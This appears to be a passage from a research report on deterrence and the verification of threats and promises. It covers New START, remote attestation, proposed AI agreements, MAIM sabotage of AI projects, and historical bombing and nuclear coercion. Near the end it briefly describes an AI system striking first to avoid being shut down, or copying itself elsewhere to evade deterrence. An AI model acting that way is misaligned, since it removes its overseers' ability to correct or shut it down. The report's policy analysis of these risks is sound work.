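A state that relies on deterrence wants its rivals to know that its weapons exist, and satellites can show them much of what they need to see. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, states can now hardly hide large-scale construction of missile silos. Warheads are harder to count, because one missile can carry several. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, inspectors could count the re-entry vehicles on a missile, each of which holds one warhead.

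New START counted bombers much more crudely, treating each as one warhead although it could carry 16 to 20 (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). The Federation of American Scientists (2010) reported that the United States had wanted to count the actual weapons, but Russia would not let inspectors into its storage bunkers. The 36 bombers at Russia's Engels base therefore counted as 36 weapons, even if the base held hundreds.

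*Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes replacing inspectors with satellites. Each side would open its silo doors and display its re-entry vehicles as a satellite passed. The pictures couldn't distinguish warheads from decoys, but they would set an upper limit on the number of warheads. That is enough for arms control, where each side wants to know that the other has no more than it admits. Deterrence needs a lower limit, because the target wants to know whether the threatener has at least as many warheads as it claims, and the pictures couldn't show that when any of the vehicles might be decoys.

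A threatener can't demonstrate its power to cause suffering without causing some, whereas a nuclear state can demonstrate its weapon on an empty test site. If the threat involved digital minds, outsiders could look for large data centers, but finding them would show only that the threatener could run large computations.

### Whether it is bound to act

Under New START, inspectors counted weapons but did not try to find out when a president would use them. For that, governments have had to rely on visible signs of intent instead, such as the American troops in Western Europe.

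An AI system could in principle offer better proof through remote attestation. A chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, a number that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it to the other side. If the fingerprint matches that of the code the other side has read, the chip is running that code.

This works only if the chip is trustworthy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems facing such features. Knowing which program is running may also reveal little about what it will do. Anyone can follow a ten-line program that punishes a fleet for sailing, but a large neural network consists of billions of numbers that are hard to interpret. *An International Agreement to Prevent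 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can say with certainty how such a system would act in situations unlike its training. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the more basic objection that requiring agents to reveal their code may be impractical.

Software is harder to verify than missiles for three further reasons. A program's owner can make any number of identical copies, so inspectors who check one learn nothing about the rest. Copies are easy to hide, since a program fits on a disk and needs no silo. The owner can also replace a program a minute after the inspectors leave, whereas nuclear forces change slowly. For example, by some estimates in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the United States could deploy 1,900 more nuclear weapons within a decade. Attestation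 would have to run continuously to catch a replacement, and it still couldn't show what the owner will want later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find the same difficulty in promises not to misuse powerful AI.

Because actors can copy and hide programs, a promise not to cause suffering may be harder to prove than a threat to cause it. To prove a threat, an actor has to show that one program controls the means of punishment and that nobody can override it. Proving the promise requires showing that no program anywhere will cause suffering, including undeclared copies. Better attestation might therefore make threats believable sooner than promises. However, threats would still be difficult to prove, because the actor would have to show that nobody can cut the power to the machine running the program.

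### Whether the target has complied

Satellites can show whether a fleet has sailed, but limits on weapons are harder to check. Nuclear states have most of their verification experience with these limits. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty* describes 18 inspections a year, regular exchanges of data, and notice within 48 hours when a missile left the factory. The negotiators also specified what equipment inspectors could bring, including two rolls of adhesive tape.

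These checks ended before New START did. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the treaty's limits. The United States stopped sharing its own data in response. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, after President Trump had declined a Russian offer to keep to its limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). In November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported no timetable and no plans for arms-control talks.

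Michael Elliott, who represented the American military chiefs in the New START negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that intelligence estimates would become less precise without inspections, and that cautious commanders would ask for more weapons. The United States and Russia's duty not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites has also lapsed, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* warned it would. If a satellite stops working, analysts may now suspect that an attack has begun. That suspicion raises a, the estimated probability of an enemy attack in the first-strike rule, even if the satellite has only broken down.

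Now suppose the threatener demands that the target not train a certain kind of AI system. Baker and colleagues divide the job of checking such a rule into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing the target declares is what it says it is, and that it has no undeclared computing. The paper describes six methods:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
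- sensors that measure, for example, a data center's power use
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Once fully developed, each of the six methods could verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the methods based on chips and devices until research advances much further. Methods based on people could start sooner, though a small, loyal team might keep its work secret. All six are designed to check projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so smaller projects could escape notice. Compliance with a demand to delete an existing system would be even harder to verify, because the target can't prove that no copy survives. The threatener might then punish a target that had complied.

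### Whether the suffering has stopped or ever began

The closest nuclear comparison is a ban on testing, where a state has to show that something didn't happen. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO 2026) has certified 307 of 337 planned monitoring facilities, including seismic stations. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. On June 22, 2020, it detected two far smaller events 12 seconds apart.

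In February 2026, the United States accused China of testing a nuclear weapon in 2020. An American official quoted in Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) said that China had hidden the test by decoupling, or muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a seismic event at the test site in several geological databases. The CTBTO said that the two events it detected were too small for it to determine their cause from its data alone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides further checks, but nobody can use them until nine more countries ratify it, so more than five years after the alleged test there was still no agreed way to find out whether it had happened.

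Explosions leave traces that experts can interpret, but it is much less clear that anyone could observe suffering in a digital mind. Inspectors with full access could establish which programs had run and for how long. They would still need a theory of consciousness to say whether any of the programs had felt anything, and experts don't agree on one. A program's own reports of pain would be weak evidence, because its owner could have trained it to produce or suppress them.

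Doubt about whether digital minds can suffer weakens a threat against them, and it also makes one kind of bluff impossible to expose. A threatener could run programs that it believes feel nothing and claim that they are in agony. If that belief is wrong, the threatener causes real suffering by mistake.

Uncertainty about machine consciousness may matter less for a promise to stop, because the two sides could agree to shut down all the machines in question. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown by checking the power supply, without settling what consciousness is. They could still miss machines hidden elsewhere. The arrangement also fails if the threatener needs the machines for ordinary work and the target suspects that ordinary AI systems can suffer, because the target would then believe the harm was continuing even if the threatener kept its promise.

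### What an inspection gives away

An inspection that proves restraint can also show an enemy where to aim. Suppose a state proves that it has only 200 mobile missiles by revealing where each one is. Its rival may now be able to destroy most of them in a first strike. The rival would then suffer less retaliation if it struck first, so a weaker suspicion of attack would be enough to make it strike.

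States can let each other count their weapons without revealing everything else about them. They can count submarines in port by satellite without tracking them at sea. Under New START, a country being inspected could cover its re-entry vehicles, as long as each had its own cover so that inspectors could still count them. The treaty also counted each heavy bomber as one warhead. This kept inspectors out of Russia's bunkers, but only because both sides accepted a count they knew was wrong.

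Inspectors could steal the AI systems they are checking. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose models, data and code, and suggest using equipment that both sides trust to analyze the information confidentially. Too much secrecy can also be destabilizing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that mutual threats to sabotage AI projects keep the peace only if rivals can see each other's progress.

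Showing a commitment to an adversary also shows how to get around it. An adversary that can read a program that punishes fleets of ten or more ships knows it can safely send nine. An agent that others can simulate has a similar problem, because they can find out in advance which threats it would give in to. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites earlier work showing that simulation can leave players worse off by making new threats possible.

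### Disclosing information on conditions

Even a state that wants to prove its strength may therefore refuse inspection and end up in a war that both sides would rather avoid. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies how AI systems could escape this problem.

In the main example, two countries dispute some territory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the territory is worth 100 and each country loses 10 by fighting. Country A doesn't know whether B is weak, with a 30 percent chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 70 percent chance. War is worth 20 to a weak B and 60 to a strong one, so each will accept an offer of at least that much. If A offers 60, B always accepts and A keeps 40. But if A thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that B is strong, it does better by offering 20. A weak B accepts, leaving A with 80, while a strong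 B fights, leaving A with 20 on average. A therefore expects 68 from the lower offer, even though it leads to war if B is strong.

A strong B could prevent this war by inviting inspectors. In many games, the option to offer proof is enough to reveal everything, because strong players prove their strength and everyone concludes that those who stay silent are weak. Here, however, the inspectors would also discover B's weak point, which is in one of two places. A surprise attack on the right place would gain A 5 and cost B 30, while an attack on the wrong place would cost A 8, so A will attack if it knows the right place but not if it has to guess. Even if A responded to the inspection by offering 70, the attack would leave B with 40, less than the 60 it expects from war. B therefore keeps the inspectors out.

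DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting each side commit itself, and reveal its information, on condition that the other does the same. B can withhold information but can't fake it. B's program reveals B's strength and weak point only to a program that will offer a strong B 70 and not attack. A's program makes that offer and doesn't attack, provided B's program discloses and accepts. A strong B then gets 70 instead of 60, and A gets 30 instead of 20, because they avoid the losses from a war. If B is weak, A can still offer it 20.

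Each program could end up waiting for the other to disclose first. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt the programs that occasionally cooperate unconditionally. Their programs use a shared source of random numbers so that all of them sometimes disclose unconditionally at the same moment. This leaves them slightly exploitable. If the chance of unconditional disclosure is 1 percent at each step, a cheat can gain at most about 2 when the largest possible payoff is 100, and about 200 when it is 10,000.

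The paper proves a result like Tennenholtz's for players with private information. Conditional disclosure can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its threat point on average, which includes every efficient outcome but also very unequal ones. In the earlier example, a threatener that doesn't know whether the target would lose 4 or 12 demands almost 12, gains 5.5 on average and punishes half the time. If a target that would lose 4 can prove it to a program committed to demanding slightly less than 4 in that case, the threatener never has to punish anyone. This prevents the suffering but makes extortion more profitable, because the threatener now gains about 8 on average.

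No current AI system or human institution can make such commitments. Each side would have to prove that the code it shared controls its behavior, and sharing that code might reveal its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the two AI systems in a sealed computing environment, where they could read each other's code and report only what both had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete everything inside it. Independently trained systems might still be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it.

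### Verification in proposed AI agreements

Current proposals for international agreements on AI rely on simpler methods. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many of the ideal technical checks were not yet feasible, but physical inspections of data centers could often replace them.

Under a more detailed 2026 proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, advanced AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The coalition would look for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers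 and intelligence agencies, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their proposal. Remote attestation is at an early stage, and owners could probably evade it if nobody knew where their chips were. Each side would suspect the other of hiding chips or running a secret project, and inspections might leak sensitive information. The limits on computing would also become less effective as methods improved. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years and would need no approval. The proposal therefore also restricts research, which means tracking thousands or tens of thousands of researchers. Scher and colleagues also concede that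 governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

The proposal would do little to verify a threat to cause suffering or a promise not to. It focuses on training and lets people keep using existing AI systems, but anyone who made digital minds suffer would do so by running existing programs. Scher and colleagues say that controlling how people run AI systems would require more invasive measures.

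## Strategic analyses of deterrence between states building advanced AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence between states building advanced AI. They were concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state tried to use it to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the threat of sabotage would discourage states from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

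The case for deterrence between states building advanced AI starts from the fear that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could get its way against any rival. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no data on how rivals would react. Supporters and critics both reason from analogies, mostly nuclear, and from assumed payoffs.

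### Threatening machines instead of people

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. espionage, to learn what a rival is building
2. covert sabotage of the project
3. open cyberattacks
4. physical attacks on data centers, as a last resort
5. broader hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), adapts the Cold War idea of city avoidance. It suggests building data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people. It also recommends that rivals explain their escalation ladders to each other and accept some inspection. A follow-up essay by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, advises states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic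 escalation. MAIM would thus keep cities safe and leave data centers vulnerable, whereas nuclear strategists wanted to protect missiles and leave cities exposed.

Threatening mass suffering is deterrence by punishment, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is deterrence by denial, like laying mines in a strait. If sabotage under MAIM goes as planned, the targeted state loses an AI project and few people, if any, die.

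A state's threat to wreck a rival's AI project is also easier to believe than a threat of mass suffering, because carrying it out gets the state what it wants. The state needs no commitment device as long as it fears the finished AI more than retaliation.

However, denial may not deter very well. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, point out that a state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or a rival destroys it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 and the attempt uses resources worth 10. If sabotage works with probability m, trying is worth 100(1 − m) − 10, so the state holds back only if m is above 90 percent. If m is 50 percent, trying is still worth 40. To deter the attempt, rivals would have to threaten punishment in the form of an additional loss of more than 80 whenever their sabotage succeeded.

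### Whether the ladder leads back to people

Better defenses could also push states to escalate. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect much tighter security around important AI projects, perhaps with large numbers of AI systems finding and fixing flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, states would have only missiles left. A state might then risk nuclear war by firing on a data center where it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system.

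Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists possible Chinese attacks on American AI in order of escalation, starting with cyberattacks and hired saboteurs. Next come frequent assassinations of leading researchers, missile strikes on data centers and the power grid, and tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure. The most severe are nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the continental United States. The purpose would still be to stop computers, but hospitals and water systems also need electricity, so in practice this would be a threat against the population.

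Delaney thinks the mildest of these attacks are far more likely than the worst, and starting with mild ones would leave time to negotiate. Nobody in this debate proposes threatening people with suffering. But if the milder steps failed, a state that believed its survival was at stake would have a strong reason to threaten whatever its rival most wanted to protect.

### The argument in three premises

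Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates the case for MAIM as three premises. Delaney assumes, for simplicity, that the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur, although Russia might have more reason to attack because it can't otherwise compete.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power.
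2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months.
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney thinks the first premise is about 70 percent likely to be true. AI systems that automate AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one, and Chinese spies would probably see this coming. But even a superintelligence might struggle to disarm a nuclear power. China can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to block its missile launchers might still leave it with dozens of warheads.

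The second premise is about 60 percent likely to be true. China would be unlikely to trust American promises, and most states will take great risks to stay sovereign. But China might fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by stealing American models. Bombing a rival's civilian AI projects would also be a radical departure from normal conduct between states.

The third premise also gets about 60 percent. American voters presumably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China might offer to limit its own AI in return. However, the United States could move its AI projects underground or spread them over many sites. It might also think China was bluffing, since China did not act on many of its earlier "final warnings".

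The descriptive conclusion is that Chinese threats or attacks will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Multiplying the probabilities of the three premises gives about 25 percent. Raising each probability by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent. Delaney also describes the 25 percent as the chance of a delay of at least six months. But the second premise already includes that delay, so its chance is the product of the first two probabilities, 42 percent.

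The normative conclusion is that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, and that altruistic people should promote this. It doesn't follow from the descriptive conclusion, because it depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers align AI, and whether a future shared with China is better or worse than one dominated by the United States. Suppose the two futures are equally good, a nuclear war would leave nothing of value, and the chance of solving alignment is 60 percent in a race and 80 percent in a slowdown. MAIM is better if it leads to nuclear war less than 25 percent of the time.

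Someone who accepts the normative conclusion should want weaker computer security in some respects. Delaney suggests not pursuing the highest security standard, so that rivals can see what is happening and can use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Hardened data centers and a threat of severe retaliation make more sense for those who would rather see the United States win.

### Knowing when to act

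Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual, so a state could enlarge its AI projects a little at a time and never give its rivals an obvious moment to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could use an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own, as a red line. They also argue that vague red lines can deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that the threat deterred anyone, because perhaps nobody wanted to take down the grid.

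The line may also be hard to recognize, because the change from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them may have no clear beginning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering.

Rivals would also have to detect that someone had crossed the line. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most AI companies have remarkably lax security, and that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but under MAIM a state that sees too little will act too late, and one that misreads what it sees may attack a harmless project.

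David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that if it were faster, states could agree on an earlier red line. An earlier line would give more warning but forbid more ordinary research, and a rival might doubt that anyone would risk a war over such research.

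Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that deterrence would last even if it worked at first. Chips and algorithms will keep improving, and developers may learn to train AI systems across many small sites. Eventually there might be no large data center to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can build a system with better verification.

### Attacking before being attacked

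Unlike mutual assured destruction, MAIM requires a state to strike first, to prevent something that hasn't happened yet. Rehman and colleagues call the threat unilateral and coercive, and worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total power is the real aggression, and that sabotage would be self-defense. They compare such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

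Hendrycks and Khoja also think some critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Delaney, questions whether retaliation would be reliable and whether a victim could identify its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can stop a project without reliable retaliation or an identified attacker. That is a fair answer about whether sabotage would work, but it doesn't show that sabotage would be safe. Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond to sabotage, but China and the United States both have them. A victim that can't identify the saboteur could also retaliate against the wrong country.

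Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a state will hold back only if it believes that its rivals see superintelligence as a mortal danger or a path to domination, and will act on that belief. In their words, key decision-makers "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". Leaders who consider superintelligence science fiction might cross a rival's threshold for retaliation without noticing.

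Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time for safety research, and that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war. But they think it could encourage states to build AI systems designed to overpower rivals, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power for themselves. They can't say whether deterrence would reduce or increase either risk overall.

Their case against racing shows how much depends on the assumed payoffs. The usual picture is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two states get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is more dangerous and less rewarding than this, so they lower the lone racer's payoff to 3 and the payoff from a mutual race to 1. (Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.)

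With the new payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, so even a small risk of sabotage would make holding back the better choice. But if its rival races, a state still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing, so mutual racing also remains stable. The case for restraint therefore depends on persuading the other side to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence and cooperation could help to do this.

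### Promising not to use the advantage

A rival has less reason to attack an AI project if it expects to be safe after the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust each other on this. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of building trust deliberately. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

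They aim to prevent a preventive war rather than to make MAIM work, but MAIM needs a similar assurance. By Schelling's reasoning, a state will stop racing only if it believes the rival threatening it won't then race ahead and dominate it. Delaney therefore expects the United States to be more willing to back down if China limits its own AI.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. First, the promise has to hold after the United States has become vastly more powerful, when penalties that matter today might seem trivial. Second, intentions change, since new leaders may take office or the same leaders may become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

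Suppose, with invented numbers, that domination is worth 1,000 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A government can't prove it is restrained by spending 50 on a show of good faith, because an aggressive one would also spend 50 to avoid a war and dominate later. A penalty for breaking a promise not to dominate works better, but only if it exceeds 1,000.

The United States could create such a penalty by keeping many of its AI chips in another country and using them remotely. The host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the chips might be worth too little to deter a country that AI had made enormously rich, and that the United States might seize them by force. A stronger guarantee would be AI systems that can't or won't help subjugate another country. Nobody knows how to build such systems reliably, prove to a rival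 that they have these limits, or ensure that their successors keep them.

Milder measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. Patell and Guest think each would probably not be enough alone. They also concede that no package they describe would fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States was both superior and hostile.

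Less certain rivals might need less reassurance. Suppose China sees an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States would gain it if it is possible, and an even chance that the United States would then use it against China. The overall danger is 12.5 percent. If China would start a war when the danger reached 10 percent, cutting only the last chance from 50 to 35 percent would lower the danger to 8.75 percent and prevent the war.

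A promise of restraint would also have to cover threats of mass suffering, because a state with a decisive advantage could make such threats with little fear of retaliation.

### Disputes over the nuclear comparison

According to Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the prospect of catastrophe restrains nuclear states but not states racing to build AI. Tan's model has two players, each deciding whether to be the first to deploy a powerful AI system. Let V be the system's value to the winner, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss to each player if it isn't, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

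first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

the other player: −(1 − π)D.

Both players suffer the catastrophe, so D cancels out when they compare these payoffs. Going first is better whenever πV > I. Tan assumes that in a nuclear standoff, a player who waits stays at peace and loses nothing, so a first strike is worthwhile only if πV > I + (1 − π)D, where V is now the value of a successful strike and π is its chance of success.

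If π = 0.5 and I = 10, an AI developer deploys whenever V is above 20, regardless of D. A nuclear state with the same π and I strikes only if V is above 120 when D is 100, and above 1,020 when D is 1,000. If V is 60 and D is 100, the AI developer expects to lose 30 by deploying and 50 by letting its rival deploy, so it deploys. Tan calls the range in which players knowingly choose an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as D increases.

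Fear of a catastrophe can speed up the race. If each player thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, each sees deploying first as a way to protect everyone. With D at 100, both would deploy no matter how little their systems were worth.

The algebra is correct, but the contrast comes from different assumptions about the rival. Tan's nuclear state expects peace if it waits, while the AI developer expects its rival to deploy anyway. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modeled the choice before a race begins, found that restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Reliable sabotage could have a similar effect, because a player that could stop its rival from deploying could wait without being exposed to the catastrophe, and a larger D would again be a reason to wait.

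Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the prize. By Tan's formulas, with D at 100, the suicide region disappears if the loser is guaranteed about 45 percent of the prize. That would require the kind of promise that Patell and Guest find hard to make believable.

Rendall and colleagues think nuclear history is a reason to take preventive war seriously. They doubt that a nuclear power would normally attack another over apparently harmless research. But in the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union gain what looked like a decisive advantage. They think a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very fast. Spy planes had photographed the missiles in 1962, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states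 could reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead and both expect to win a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja use the nuclear comparison mainly as a teaching aid and base their case on features of AI. They argue that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that it worked even though its assumptions held only imperfectly. This is a reason not to dismiss MAIM for being strange or imperfect, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls nuclear deterrence itself uncertain and unsustainable, and warns that careless use of AI in nuclear operations would make it more so. If that is right, MAIM would need to be more reliable than nuclear deterrence.

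In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth finds a closer parallel in brinkmanship and recalls Schelling's image of two adversaries holding matches in a room full of gasoline. He thinks the comparison fails once AI systems become players themselves, because they don't necessarily share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe.

Rendall and colleagues describe how such a system could end up in a standoff with people. If the system expected people to shut it down, and people expected it to seize control, each side might have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. Threatening to destroy the system's data center might not deter it if it had already copied itself elsewhere.

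## The historical record: bombing of civilians, nuclear threats and near-accidents

Governments have often tried to coerce each other by hurting civilians, and since 1945 some have been able to threaten to do so with nuclear weapons. None of this history involves advanced AI or digital minds, so it applies only by analogy to the threats of mass suffering this report considers.

### Bombing civilians

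Bombing cities to make a government give in is the closest historical equivalent to a threat of mass suffering. Harrison writes in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* that influential thinkers before the world wars believed the threat of blockade, and later of bombing, would deter aggression. These threats prevented neither war. Most of the evidence on bombing therefore concerns compellence, in which one side tries to force the other to give in after the bombing has begun.

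*Bombing to Win* (Pape, 1996) examines all 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War. For each, Pape asked whether military pressure made the target accept the attacker's demands and, if so, what kind of pressure. He concluded that coercion usually works through denial, by convincing the target that it can't win. Punishing civilians was the most common strategy for strategic bombing, but Pape wrote in his 2022 article *Hammer and Anvil* that it rarely if ever worked.

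American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 failed to stop the insurgency in the South. In 1972 a similar campaign helped bring the North to the negotiating table, although it killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage. Pape argues that the second campaign was more effective because the North had switched from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which aircraft and South Vietnamese troops could stop. However, the United States was also asking for less by then, since the 1973 agreement let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South.

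Pape identifies only one case in a century where he thinks punishing civilians may have worked, which is Kosovo in 1999. NATO bombs killed about 500 Serb civilians before Serbia gave up the province. Even there, he thinks it more likely that the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, gave in because he feared a ground invasion.

*When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (Horowitz and Reiter, 2001) statistically analyzed all attempts at coercion by air power from 1917 to 1999. Of the 53 attempts, 19 succeeded, or 36 percent (quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?*, 2013). Attackers were more likely to succeed when the target's armed forces were more vulnerable, and less likely when they demanded a change of leadership. The vulnerability of the target's civilians made no difference, and neither did whether the target was a democracy.

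Under the compliance rule, p × H > b, these failures had little to do with credibility, because a government whose cities are burning has no reason to doubt that the attacker will bomb them. H was probably too small, either because conventional bombs could do only limited further harm or because the government cared less about its civilians than about winning. Japan fought on for five months after a single American raid on Tokyo killed around 100,000 people in March 1945. A threatener able to inflict far more suffering might do better, but only if the target government cared about that suffering.

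According to an essay in War on the Rocks, critics of Pape often found his categories of punishment, risk, denial and decapitation (killing the enemy's leaders) too mechanistic. Real campaigns mix these strategies, and their effects can be hard to separate, as in the surrender of Japan. Within three days of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union declared war on Japan and the United States dropped a second atomic bomb. Pape attributes the surrender mainly to Japan's vulnerability to invasion, while others credit the bombs.

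There is also a problem of selection. A government that can win on the battlefield has less need to bomb cities, so punishment may have a poor record partly because attackers use it in hard cases. And a threat that works at once may never turn into a campaign. In May 1940 German bombers destroyed the center of Rotterdam, and the Dutch commander surrendered the same day after Germany threatened to do the same to Utrecht. (His army was losing anyway.)

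### Threats by nuclear states

Nuclear weapons raise H far beyond what conventional bombers could threaten. *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017) tests whether this makes threats more likely to succeed, using a dataset of 210 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. Some threats came from several states at once, so the dataset contains 242 pairs of threatener and target. The threatener had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the threatener didn't have to use force.

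States with nuclear weapons succeeded with ten of their threats, or 20 percent, while states without them succeeded with 32 percent. When only the threatening state had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent. After Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for conventional power, the stakes and other factors, the estimated chance of success was 29 percent for nuclear states and 41 percent for non-nuclear states, a difference small enough to be random. Nuclear weapons may therefore not make threats less effective, but there is no sign that they make them more effective.

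They argue that a state making demands seldom has enough at stake to justify a nuclear attack, and that its target knows this. The American nuclear arsenal didn't get the embassy hostages out of Tehran, although releasing them would have done little harm to Iran's security. Nuclear states also pushed about as hard as other states, making a show of military force in 78 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for the others.

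Success rates can mislead, though, because they don't measure how much a state demands. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva imagines a strong state that demands 90 percent of whatever is in dispute and a weak one that demands 30 percent. If each gets its way half the time, they have the same success rate, but on average the strong state gains 45 percent and the weak one 15. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states make demands over more important issues. Territory or leadership was at issue in 51 percent of nuclear states' demands and 72 percent of other states' demands. This is a good answer to the worry that nuclear states' demands involve higher stakes, but a state can also ask for too much in a minor dispute.

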